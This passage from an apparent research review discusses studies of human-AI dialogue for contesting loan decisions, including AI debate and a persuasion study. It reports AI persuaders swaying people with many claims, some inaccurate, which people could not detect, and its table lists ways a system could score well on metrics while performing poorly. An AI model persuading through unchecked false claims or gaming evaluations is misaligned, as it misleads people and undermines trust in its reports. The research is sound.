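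Conversation therefore made people more dependent on wrong advice in one study and less dependent in the other. This may be because the deliberation group had to commit to a view on each attribute and defend it, whereas the loan chats mostly gave people more material about the AI's view. Extra time doesn't explain the difference, since the people who chatted about loans also spent much longer than those who got no explanation. But the deliberation system differed in several ways from the system it was compared with, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The deliberation study also used a weaker AI, which gave people more to object to.

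### People who start out disagreeing

In the loan and admissions tasks, participants disagreed with the AI only if they happened to reach a different answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded what people believed in advance and arranged for about half of them to start out wrong. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One was supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who thinks these never existed will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research on them.

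In one experiment, participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from 2025, that argued for opposite answers in three short turns each. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another experiment, a single copy argued for one answer, sometimes the wrong one, and took questions. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

A bank's dialogue system resembles the single advocate. If the bank is wrong about the applicant, its system will defend the refusal with whatever arguments it has, and asking questions may not be enough to expose the mistake. Adding a second system that argues for the applicant might work better. However, the debate group began about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and a significant gain in only one group doesn't show that the two gains differ significantly.

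Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate on one question helped people do better on a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, and they describe the benefit as transferring, but the p-value was 1.0, so chance could easily explain the rise. For the applicant, transfer would mean understanding how the bank treats income in general, rather than only accepting that one refusal was right.

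### Why a changed mind is weak evidence

Some of these studies, like the simulated argumentative exchanges, count a dialogue as successful when the person comes to agree with the system. Research on persuasion gives reasons to doubt this measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, whom the researchers paid to prepare.

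Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader. A bank would probably welcome a dialogue system that persuaded 48% of the applicants who disputed a refusal.

But people who changed their minds hadn't necessarily learnt something true. The average AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate ones did. People also couldn't tell when a persuader was unreliable. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly linked as true ones to the feeling of having learnt a lot, so asking people whether they learnt anything wouldn't reveal whether what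 they learnt was true.

Most of the effect also faded. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the shift in opinion from an AI conversation had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Agreement at the end of a conversation may therefore be a poor guide to what a person will think when they next apply for a loan. The fading doesn't prove that nobody understood the arguments, because people can forget what they once understood, and policy questions often have no agreed answer to check understanding against.

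When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and speed, it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, and its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. A dialogue game's protocol can impose a similar limit. EQR, for instance, allows one new objection or question per turn, although a single move could still contain a long message full of claims. An applicant who has to deal with one reason at a time is more likely to notice a false one.

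### Choosing what to measure

The studies use the word "success" for quite different things, and a poor system can do well on most of them.

| Measure | How researchers obtained it | How a poor system could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | A quiz about the explanation, or a test of predicting the model | By explaining a bad decision clearly |
| Satisfaction | Ratings after the conversation | By being pleasant and easy to follow |
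| Agreement | Acceptance of a prediction, or a change of opinion | By making many claims, true or false |
| Appropriate reliance | Separate results for right and wrong advice | By doing well on one and hiding the other in an average |
| Correction of wrong decisions | Not measured in these studies | By reversing every decision that someone disputes |

A dialogue can improve one of these measures and worsen another. People who deliberated about admissions made better decisions than those given ordinary explanations, but trusted the AI less. They were also less satisfied than people who worked without any AI, perhaps because arguing is tiring. A company that chose its dialogue system by customer ratings might therefore reject the one that led to better decisions. Asking the loan applicant to predict the model's answer in a new case would test comprehension better than a quiz like the one about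 Roomie, because prediction requires more than repeating a sentence from the explanation.

Appropriate reliance is a suitable measure for the loan officer, who can accept or reject the system's advice. For the applicant, who has no such choice, it matters whether the bank reverses a wrong refusal when given a good reason, without also giving in to bad ones. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* came closest to testing this because its AI could change its opinion, but the study measured the accuracy of the participants' final decisions, not of the AI's revised opinions.

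A study could measure correction directly by having people dispute refusals that the researchers already know to be right or wrong. Some participants would get good evidence, such as the employer's letter, and others only a plausible excuse. If 20 of 100 disputed refusals are wrong, a system that never reverses a refusal ends up with 20 mistakes, and one that reverses them all ends up with 80. A system that reverses 15 of the wrong refusals and 8 of the right ones ends up with 13. The bank could then have a loan officer review the same cases using a short objection form, to see whether the dialogue leads to fewer mistakes.
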